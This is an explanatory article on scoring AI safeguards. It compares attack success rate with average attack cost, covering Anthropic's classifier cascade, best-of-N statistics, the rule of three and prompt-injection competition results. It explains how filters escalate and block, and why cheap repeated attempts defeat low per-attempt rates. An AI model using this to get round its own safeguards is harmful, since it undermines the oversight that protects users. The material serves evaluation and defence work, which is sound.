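# Measuring the robustness of AI safeguards when an attack needs to succeed only occasionally: average attack cost and success rate

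## Two ways to score a defence

A safeguard is any layer meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. It may be training that makes a model refuse certain requests, or a separate filter on what users send and what the model writes back. No safeguard now in use stops every attack, so a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a measure of how well the safeguard resists attack. Evaluators have mostly used either the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that get through, or the average attack cost, which is the money, time or computation an attacker spends for each attack that gets through.

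A defence that does well on one measure often does well on the other. But the two measures can also rank the same pair of defences in opposite orders, mainly when an attacker can easily try again or needs only one success. For example, a filter that stops 99% of attacks will probably let at least one through if an attacker uses a script to send a few hundred.

### A filter at work

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such filter in detail. It guards the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter consists of classifiers, which are models that score an input or an output and block it when the score passes a set threshold. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what Claude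 may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules permit college chemistry homework, for example, but forbid the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals.

Suppose a student asks Claude how nerve agents affect the body. As Claude writes its answer, it computes many internal numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of those numbers, scores how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the numbers anyway. The score is a moving average over recent tokens, so a single odd word does not trigger the probe. If the score stays below the probe's threshold, the student gets the answer.

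If the probe's score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that uses more computation, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned for this task. This classifier scores the answer together with the question that prompted it. The system then takes a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and blocks the answer only if the sum is too high. The probe can be very sensitive because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little extra computation and the student never notices it.

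Anthropic ran the system for a month from 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a filter normally scores live traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the combined score flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would get a second look and 500 would be blocked.

Some of those 500 will be from people like the student. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that a classifier wrongly blocks, is easy to misstate. Anthropic presents the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues give it as the share of all traffic, including attackers' requests, that the system flagged. The error is small here because, if nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate cannot have been much above 0.05% and may have been lower.

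Lowering the classifier's threshold makes it catch more attacks but also block more students. A filter that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero. Anthropic deliberately went some way in that direction when it launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It accepted that some of the blocked requests would very likely be benign. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to separate harmful requests from benign ones more precisely, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in its own tests.

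A success rate means little without the false-positive rate at which the evaluator measured it. When Cunningham and colleagues compared earlier versions of their filter, they set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. The versions' refusal rates still differed on Anthropic's own traffic, ranging from 0.036% to 0.073%.

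### Attempts, successes and costs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers look for both by red-teaming, which means authorising people to attack the system before anyone else does. Each try against one target is an attempt, and a judge, which can be a person or an automated system, decides whether it succeeded.

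The attack success rate then has a simple formula, which an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* gives in its usual form:

attack success rate = (successful attempts ÷ all attempts) × 100%

Some evaluators calculate the success rate per harmful request instead of per attempt. These are different quantities when evaluators allow several attempts per request, so a reported rate has to come with its denominator. Anthropic states that the first generation of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

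The cost measure counts what the attacker spends, including on failures:

expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

If every attempt costs the same, the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At a 4.4% success rate, a success costs about $23 if each attempt costs $1, and about $2,270 if each attempt costs $100.

A developer can therefore raise the average attack cost without changing the success rate. Anthropic now does something similar with Claude Opus 5.5. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually re-runs it on a less capable model and tells the user, but it blocks some categories of request outright. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* adds that users are charged for certain refusals, including those by the biology classifiers, even when the model has produced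 no output, in order "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge raises the cost of each failed attempt but does not change the share of attempts that succeed, so an evaluator who reported only the success rate would miss its effect. Users whom the classifier blocks by mistake also pay, which is presumably why Anthropic applies the charge only where it says its false-positive rates are lowest.

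Anthropic's red-teaming of the new filter produced both kinds of figure. The company asked participants to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, as judged by language models. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, participants found one, which had taken 30 hours to discover. The rate was therefore 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. This rate is not comparable to the 4.4% above, because the numerator counts strategies that mostly work and the denominator includes every query that red-teamers sent while searching for one.

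The two measures lead to different conclusions about two of the intermediate versions. One version sent every exchange through a single large classifier, and red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The other put a small classifier in front of the large one to save money, and red-teamers found 5 in 569,000. The rates are nearly equal, at 0.00885 and 0.00878 per thousand queries, but the time needed to find a vulnerability favours the more expensive single classifier. Vulnerabilities in the cheaper version took 33 hours to find on average, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as less than for the single classifier, where the only attack that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours. Both comparisons are weak evidence because they rest on only two discoveries for one version and five for the other.

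### The same choice in image recognition

Researchers who study image recognition faced this choice years earlier. A small change to a photograph, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier give it the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. For any image, d is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers often measure this size by the largest change to any single pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale that computers use to store brightness.

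Given n test images, an author could report the average of the smallest changes:

mean smallest change = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

Or the author could fix a limit, ε, and report the share of images that an attacker can flip without exceeding it:

success rate at ε = (number of images with d ≤ ε) ÷ n

Researchers were split between the two measures. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on image classifiers, traces the split to the design of the attacks. Some algorithms search for the smallest change that works, and their inventors reported its mean or median size. Others do as much damage as they can within a given ε, and their inventors reported a success rate. Results reported in one form could not be converted into the other.

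An early paper that reported both kinds of number is by Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They defined the adversarial frequency as the probability that an image drawn at random has a smallest change of at most ε:

frequency = Pr[d ≤ ε]

This is the success rate at ε under another name. Alongside it they defined the adversarial severity, the average smallest change among only those images that fail within ε:

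severity = E[d | d ≤ ε]

A lower severity score is worse, because it means a smaller change is enough to fool the classifier. Later papers have not always restricted the average to images whose smallest change is within ε. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) defines severity as the average over all images, which makes it independent of the choice of ε but identical to the mean smallest change.

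Bastani and colleagues set ε at 20 and tested a network that reads handwritten digits. Its frequency was 7.15% and its severity 12.4. They then trained it further on adversarial examples found by their own algorithm. After two rounds, the frequency had fallen to 5.03% and the severity to 11.7. Fewer images could be altered to fool the network, but those that could needed slightly smaller changes on average. A network that classifies small colour photographs did far worse, with a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82.

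They thought frequency was typically more important than severity, because a network with a low frequency is robust most of the time, and they used severity to distinguish networks with similar frequencies. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) repeats this judgement. It is sound if the images arrive at random, as when the light changes around a camera. It is much less obviously sound if an attacker picks the images, because the attacker will look for images on which the network is not robust.

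Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the network. Finding the true smallest change is intractable, so every published figure comes from a particular attack, and a weak attack makes the defence look stronger than it is. On the same digit network, with the same ε, Bastani and colleagues measured a frequency of 7.15% with their own algorithm and 1.32% with an older one. A third method, quick and popular at the time, changed the network's answer on one image in 10,000. When they trained the network on examples from the older algorithm, it learned to resist that one attack. Its frequency fell to 0.99% when measured with the older algorithm, but only to 6.97% when measured with theirs.

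### From single figures to curves

Evaluators can avoid choosing between the measures by reporting results at every attack budget. An attack budget is the limit the evaluator puts on the attacker, and in image recognition it has usually meant ε. Cinà and colleagues plot the share of images that the classifier still gets right as ε grows from zero. The curve starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and falls to zero.

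Both of the older measures can be read off this curve. Its height at a given ε is one minus the success rate at that ε. The area under it, out to where it reaches zero, equals the mean smallest change, if images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack count as needing a change of zero. This is because an image that flips at a change of 7 adds its small share to the curve's height from 0 to 7 and nothing after that, so the areas contributed by all the images add up to the mean. The success rate describes only one point on the curve, while the mean reduces the whole curve to a single number that curves of very different shapes can share.

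AttackBench uses the curves to rank attacks, not defences. It takes the smallest change that any tested attack found for each image, combines these into a best-known curve, and measures how far each attack falls short of it. The benchmark tested 102 implementations and allowed each at most 2,000 passes through the target model per image. An attack's score depended heavily on its code. One well-known attack scored 90.9% of the best-known result in its inventors' version but 26% in another software library, because the library's version restarted its search five times and ran out of passes. An evaluator using that library would have thought the defence much stronger than it was.

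A limit on the change in pixel values restricts how visible the tampering may be, rather than how much effort the attacker spends. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, came closer to measuring effort by including the attacker's computing time in the budget along with the size of the change, then comparing curves of accuracy against budget. In attacks on language models, the prompt doesn't need to look like anything in particular, so effort is most of what there is to measure. The formulas still apply if d is the number of hours, dollars or queries needed to break a given target.

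### Two defences

The two measures can diverge widely. Suppose defence A always takes 10 hours to break, while defence B takes 200 hours on 95% of targets and 10 minutes on the other 5%. The attacker cannot tell in advance which targets are weak.

The average time to break a target is 10 hours for A. For B it is 0.95 × 200 hours plus 0.05 × 10 minutes, or about 190 hours, which makes B nineteen times as strong as A on this measure.

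An attacker could instead spend only 10 minutes on each target before moving on. This never works against A, but it works on one in twenty targets protected by B, so the attacker expects to try twenty targets to succeed once. That takes 200 minutes (3 hours 20 minutes), a third of the time A would have taken.

| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to break a target | 10 hours | about 190 hours |
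| Success rate at 10 minutes per target | 0% | 5% |
| Success rate at 10 hours per target | 100% | 5% |
| Expected time per success, for an attacker free to move on | 10 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Success rate alone can still mislead an evaluator. At a budget of 10 hours per target, B looks far better than A, with 5% of attacks succeeding against 100%. The order reverses at any budget from 10 minutes up to just short of 10 hours, where A never breaks and B still breaks 5% of the time, but an evaluator would see this only by testing at one of those budgets. Bastani and colleagues' two measures, frequency and severity, show the problem even at 10 hours. B has a frequency of 5% and a severity of 10 minutes, and the severity should alarm its owner.

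Which defence is better depends on whether the attacker needs any one target or all of them. Skipping the hard targets works when any target will do. Suppose instead that the targets are eight questions and the attacker needs all of them answered, as someone following a long technical procedure might. Breaking all eight takes 80 hours under A and, on average, about 1,520 under B.

To judge a defence from these figures, an evaluator needs to know what the attacker wants and what resources the attacker has, and then choose the measure that fits. The people responsible for the system have to decide how many successful attacks would cause the harm they fear, which may be just one for some harms. Whoever approves a release, whether a developer or a regulator, has to use both decisions to set a requirement for what a classifier must withstand before it goes into use.

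## What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attacker who can retry has a higher chance of success than the success rate per attempt. How much higher depends on whether the attempts are independent and whether some harmful requests are easier to get through than others.

### Independent attempts

Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the attempts before it. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker has succeeded at least once:

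success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds within 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th.

For small p, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−kp), so the result depends almost entirely on the product kp. If a developer cuts the success rate to a tenth of what it was, an attacker with a fixed number of attempts is much less likely to succeed, but one who can automate ten times as many attempts is about as likely to succeed as before. The average wait for a success is 1/p attempts, here 100, which is the expected cost per success measured in attempts.

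Real attempts are seldom independent. Sending the same prompt again to a model that always gives the same answer doesn't raise the attacker's chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard to get through. To relax this, let each request have its own p, drawn from a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b:

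density at p = p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) ÷ B(a, b)

B(a, b) is the constant that makes the area under the curve equal to 1. The average of p is a ÷ (a + b). When a is well below 1 and b is above 1, p is very close to zero for most requests and much higher for a few.

A request with success probability p is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. The share of all requests still unbroken is the average of this over the Beta curve. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p), from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the area under the new curve is B(a, b + N) ÷ B(a, b). Written out with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, the result is:

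share unbroken after N attempts = [Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + N) ÷ Γ(a + b + N)]

The bracket on the left does not depend on N. Call it C. The bracket on the right shrinks roughly like N^(−a) as N grows. (If a is 1, for example, it is exactly 1 ÷ (b + N).) So for large N:

share broken within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a), where C = Γ(a + b) ÷ Γ(b)

Three hypothetical defences each have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt. Under the uniform defence, every request has a success probability p of exactly 1%. Under the uneven defence, p varies across requests and follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. Under the split defence, 1% of requests always get through and the other 99% never do.

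| Attempts per request | Uniform | Uneven | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request could not distinguish these defences. Under the uneven defence, attacks on half of all requests succeed less than once in about 16,000 attempts. An attacker would need roughly 220,000 attempts per request to break 63% of requests, compared with 100 under the uniform defence. For a given average success rate, the share of requests broken is always highest when all requests are equally difficult. Putting the average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives an upper bound on that share, provided the attempts are independent.

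As with defence B earlier, a success rate that varies between requests does not protect against an attacker who will accept any target and tries each one only once. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of success under all three defences, so 100 attempts on 100 randomly chosen requests succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

### Predicting a large budget from a small one

Evaluators don't know a and b in advance, and making thousands of attempts on every request is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the curve from a small number of attempts and extends it to larger numbers. "Best-of-N" means the attacker makes N attempts and keeps any that works.

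The evaluator starts by attacking each harmful request n times and counting the successes. A fitting procedure then looks for the a and b that make those counts most likely. The procedure treats the counts as noisy: a request that survived 100 attempts may be unbreakable, or it may have a p of 0.5% and have survived by luck, which would happen about 61% of the time. Finally, the evaluator takes the share already broken within n attempts, S, and extends it to N:

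predicted share broken within N attempts = 1 − (1 − S) × (n ÷ N)^a

C cancels out, so an error in estimating b has little effect. If a is 0.37, making ten times as many attempts leaves 10^(−0.37), or about 43%, of the surviving requests unbroken.

A simpler method would treat each request's measured success rate as its true rate, p, and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^N. This method fails for requests with no successes so far, because it predicts that attacks on them will never succeed.

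Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. They used twelve set-ups, combining three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges. For each set-up, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then used a random sample of 100 of those attempts to predict the share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts. The new method's predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. In one set-up, the true share was 92.6%; the new method predicted 89.4% and the simpler one 77.2%.

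The errors lean in the unsafe direction. The method predicted too low a share in nine of the twelve set-ups, by as much as 6 points in one of them. The Beta curve itself passed a statistical check of fit in nine, and the poorer fits tended to have too many requests that nearly always or almost never broke. Feng and colleagues also give a version for the case where some share of requests, π, can never be broken:

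share broken within N attempts ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−a))

This matters for extrapolation because the basic model implies that repeated attempts eventually succeed on every request. The split defence is the extreme case, where π is 99%.

The approximation is also inaccurate when b is large and N is not. For the uneven defence at 10 attempts, it gives 0.6%, but the exact value is 7.0%. Replacing N with N + b + (a − 1)/2 removes almost all of this error.

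Attacks can change places as the budget grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted curves imply that a model trained to write adversarial text succeeded on about 27% of single attempts, while random changes to spelling and capital letters succeeded on about 15%. By the 15th attempt the random changes were ahead, and by the 1,000th they had broken 93% of requests against 75%. The trained attack had the smaller a, 0.16 against 0.37. (The paper remarks at one point that a small a makes risk rise quickly, but its own formula and results show the reverse.)

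The formula can also be used to estimate how many attempts are needed to break a target share of requests, which converts a success rate into a measure of effort. For one attack on the Llama model, Feng and colleagues predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true number was 484. Their other two predictions were less accurate, at 382 attempts when the true number was 320, and 197 when it was 223.

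It is unclear how far this carries over to a well-defended model. Every set-up in the main test ended with at least 72% of requests broken, the extrapolation covered only a factor of ten, and neither target was a frontier model. A defence that held attacks to a 1% success rate would leave far fewer successes to fit. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over many requests would probably help. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues' estimate of *a* was most precise with about 10 attempts on each of 1,000 requests.

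### Rare failures across a whole deployment

A developer may care less about one persistent attacker than about everything users will send in a year. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a particular query draws out a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. If the deployed model receives n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and answers each once, then:

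chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk usually comes from the few most dangerous queries, and a small test set is unlikely to include them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst queries in the test set. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is. They then extend the line to forecast the worst query in 10,000 or 100,000. Extreme value theory justifies this method. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

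A test of this method used 100,000 machine-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Across all settings the figure was 72%, but the average miss was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

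Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, because that can be calculated without generating any answers. In a smaller test that sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues predicted when the worst query would succeed on more than half of attempts, and they were correct 75% of the time.

Estimating p by sampling answers is slow when p is tiny. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a faster method, importance sampling, which steers the model towards harmful answers so that they turn up often, then corrects the count for the steering. This estimates p for one query, while Jones and colleagues forecast how the model will respond to queries not yet seen.

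The forecasts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, for both the worst query and the whole deployment, assume that users will send the same mixture of queries the evaluator tested. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to the particular defence, often by using its answers, and no extrapolation from a fixed set of prompts can account for this.

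### Any success or every success

So far a request has counted as broken if any attempt on it succeeds. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, propose a stricter count, in which a jailbreak succeeds only if all k evaluations of it come out as harmful. If attempts are independent, the two counts are:

any success in k attempts = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k

all k attempts succeed = average of p^k

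Counting requests on which any attempt succeeds, rather than those on which every attempt succeeds, can reverse a ranking of defences. With two attempts, the split defence ranks best on the first measure, with at least one success on 1% of requests, compared with 1.9% under the uneven defence and 1.99% under the uniform one. It ranks worst on the second, since both attempts succeed on that same 1% of requests, compared with 0.1% under the uneven defence and 0.01% under the uniform one.

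The right count depends on how much a failure hurts the attacker. An attacker who can recognise a good answer and discard the rest needs only one success. A jailbreak that works on half of its attempts will work within five attempts 97% of the time, so its unreliability offers little protection. The stricter count is right when the attacker wants to sell a dependable jailbreak or risks losing an account with each failure.

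Monteuuis and colleagues ran four kinds of attack against five openly available models. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, and one attack fell from 96% to 80%. They take this as evidence that published success rates are too high, but the drop disappeared entirely when they removed the randomness from the automated judge. It therefore came from the judge's inconsistent verdicts, not from jailbreaks that stopped working. The precision of the figures is also in doubt, because the main text describes a set of 10 prompts and an appendix gives 1,000.

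### Results by number of attempts

The best public data on repeated attempts come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI agent instructions that override its rules, often by hiding them in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a month-long public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and about 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Yet every model failed at least once on every harmful behaviour that the organisers set as a target, so the success rate per behaviour was 100%.

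Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One query broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries broke nearly all of them on most models. These rates are far above 3.4% because the attacks had already worked at least once. They show how quickly an attacker with a good collection of known attacks would succeed, not how quickly a newcomer would.

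In a follow-up competition, participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, so the success rate stayed about the same throughout. This is consistent with the flattening curves above, which show the share of scenarios broken, because a second success on the same scenario doesn't raise that share.

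Some developers now publish attack success rates by number of attempts. The most complete series is for Claude Opus 4.5, from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. VentureBeat reports rates for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200, without added safeguards. With safeguards, the rate within 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

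Later figures stop at 15 attempts and come from a newer benchmark, so they aren't comparable with the Opus 4.5 series. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news digest, Anthropic changed benchmarks because its models had nearly saturated the old one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reprints the results, which show attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 20.0% within 15 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

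The last column of this table applies 1 − (1 − p)^k to each single-attempt rate.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If every target were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
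| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap is widest at the largest budgets. Large differences in difficulty between scenarios would produce this pattern, but so would attempts that resemble one another. Even so, Opus 5's success rate was ten times as high with 15 attempts as with one.

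An attack success rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. On the newer benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, but VentureBeat reports a success rate of 7.03% for an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.

### When no attack succeeds

A test in which every attack fails does not show that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

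(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a success rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes. One success in those 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The Decoder reports in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 test scenarios with safeguards on. Without safeguards, the attack success rate was 3.7%. By the rule of three, an attacker might still be able to break up to 2.3% of such scenarios with safeguards on.

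The number of independent attempts can be much smaller than the number of attempts. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to email an assistant built on Opus 4.6 and make it reveal a secret file. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. If every email counts as an independent attempt, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.05%. But one person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and obvious attacks made the assistant more likely to treat later emails in the same batch as suspicious, until Irarrázaval changed the set-up. After about 500 emails, the assistant had written in its memory that it was probably part of a security exercise. The limit rises to 0.15% if each person counts as one attempt, and to 0.6% if only the first 500 emails count.

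Clean attempts also have to cover enough different requests. Suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 attempts on the split defence, trying 10 requests 300 times each. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10 is among the 1% of requests that always get through. In that case, the evaluator would report a success rate below 0.1% when the true average is 1%.

Even a test with properly independent attempts gives less assurance than it appears to. If n failed attempts put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 3/n, an attacker who makes n attempts against a defence at that limit succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about 95%. A tester therefore has to make many more attempts than the attacker will. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5% chance of success, the tester would need about 5,800 attempts with no successes.

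## Attack cost measured in money and computation

A defence that takes 1,000 attempts to break is strong if each attempt costs the attacker $40 and weak if each costs a tenth of a cent. An evaluator therefore has to include the cost of each attempt when comparing how hard defences are to break.

### From a success rate to a price

The expected cost per success, as defined earlier, is the average cost of an attempt, c, divided by the share of attempts that succeed, p:

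expected cost per success = c ÷ p

If attempts are independent, this is also the average amount the attacker spends up to and including the first success. On average, (1 − p) ÷ p failures come before it. If a failed attempt costs f and a successful one costs s, then:

expected cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

The two formulas agree because c equals p × s + (1 − p) × f. When p is small, the attacker spends nearly all the money on failed attempts.

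Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that evaluators should report this figure alongside the success rate. Irregular is a company that tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It sets a model a challenge, such as breaking into a system, and runs the model many times because its output varies from run to run. These are its results for one leading model on two challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
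|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Spreading through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model succeeded more often on the second challenge, but each success cost over four times as much. Irregular thinks evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, because many attackers could afford these sums.

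These figures measure a model's ability to attack, but the same arithmetic applies when the model is the target. In the prompt-injection tests described earlier, 0.2% of single attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. If an attempt cost five cents, a success would cost an average of $25 for an attacker willing to accept any target. That is about the same as the average cost of a success on Irregular's encryption challenge, because the success rate and the price per attempt are both about a ninth of what they were there.

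### How the evaluator's choices change the price

Successful runs cost less than failed ones because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failed run can continue until the evaluator's limit. Irregular stopped runs after 100 steps on the first challenge and 1,000 on the second, which partly explains the difference in cost. By Irregular's figures, an average failed run on the second challenge cost about $41.60, and failed runs made up more than 99% of the expected cost per success.

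An attacker could save money by stopping runs sooner. Successful runs on the second challenge cost $7.15 on average, so at least half of them cost no more than twice that, or $14.30; otherwise the average would have been above $7.15. If the attacker stops every run at $14.30, at least half of the successes remain, and the success rate is at least 2.08%. The expected cost per success is then at most $14.30 ÷ 0.0208, or about $690, compared with $965 under Irregular's limit. The true saving could be much larger. A published cost per success is therefore an upper estimate of what the same attack would cost under a better stopping rule.

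Irregular objects to fixed step limits because they make results depend on an arbitrary cutoff as well as the model's ability. It suggests stopping instead at a cost that reflects what the relevant attackers could spend.

The estimated cost per success is also uncertain when it is based on few successes. Irregular does not report how many runs produced its two rates, but says evaluators typically make a few dozen or a hundred. If the 1.7% rate came from two successes in 118 runs, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.2% to 6%. At $3.81 a run, that interval corresponds to an expected cost of about $64 to $1,850 per success.

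When no attempt succeeds, c ÷ p has no finite value, but an evaluator can still put a lower limit on it. By the rule of three, n failed attempts put the 95% upper limit on p at about 3/n. The lower limit on the cost is then:

c ÷ (3/n) = (n × c) ÷ 3

When no attack succeeds, the minimum estimated cost of a success is a third of what the evaluator spent on the test. Irregular contrasts a challenge that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one that the evaluator abandoned after $2. The first result suggests that a success costs at least about $3,300, and the second that it costs at least 67 cents. Evaluators who report that no attack succeeded should therefore state how much they spent.

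### What a price in dollars leaves out

Irregular lists four limits to its measure, all of which also apply to safeguards. One is that costs vary between attackers. A group that has built its own tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the evaluator's set-up may pay more. Irregular recommends allowing a margin for attackers with better or cheaper methods.

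Prices also fall. In Irregular's example, a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year. If the cost of each attempt to break a safeguard fell as much, the developer would have to cut the attack success rate to a tenth to keep the cost per success unchanged. Irregular suggests repeating tests regularly, or publishing the number of tokens used so that readers can apply current prices.

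The third limit is that money is not the main constraint for every attacker. Some worry more about being detected, or about losing their only way in if an attempt fails. The last limit is that a test environment usually lacks the monitoring and active defences of a live system. The $965 was the cost of solving an exercise, and breaking into a company with a security team would probably cost more. For a jailbreak, the test might leave out account suspensions and the hours spent opening new accounts.

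Because of the first two limits, a dollar figure needs a date and a description of the attacker. Reports should also give the number of attempts and the success rate, because readers can't recalculate the cost from the final figure alone.

### Computation as a unit of effort

Counting computation avoids the problem of changing prices. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. A trillion of them make one TFLOP. For each token it processes, a language model uses roughly two operations per parameter, one of the numbers it learned in training. A model with a billion parameters therefore uses about 1 TFLOP on an exchange of 500 tokens.

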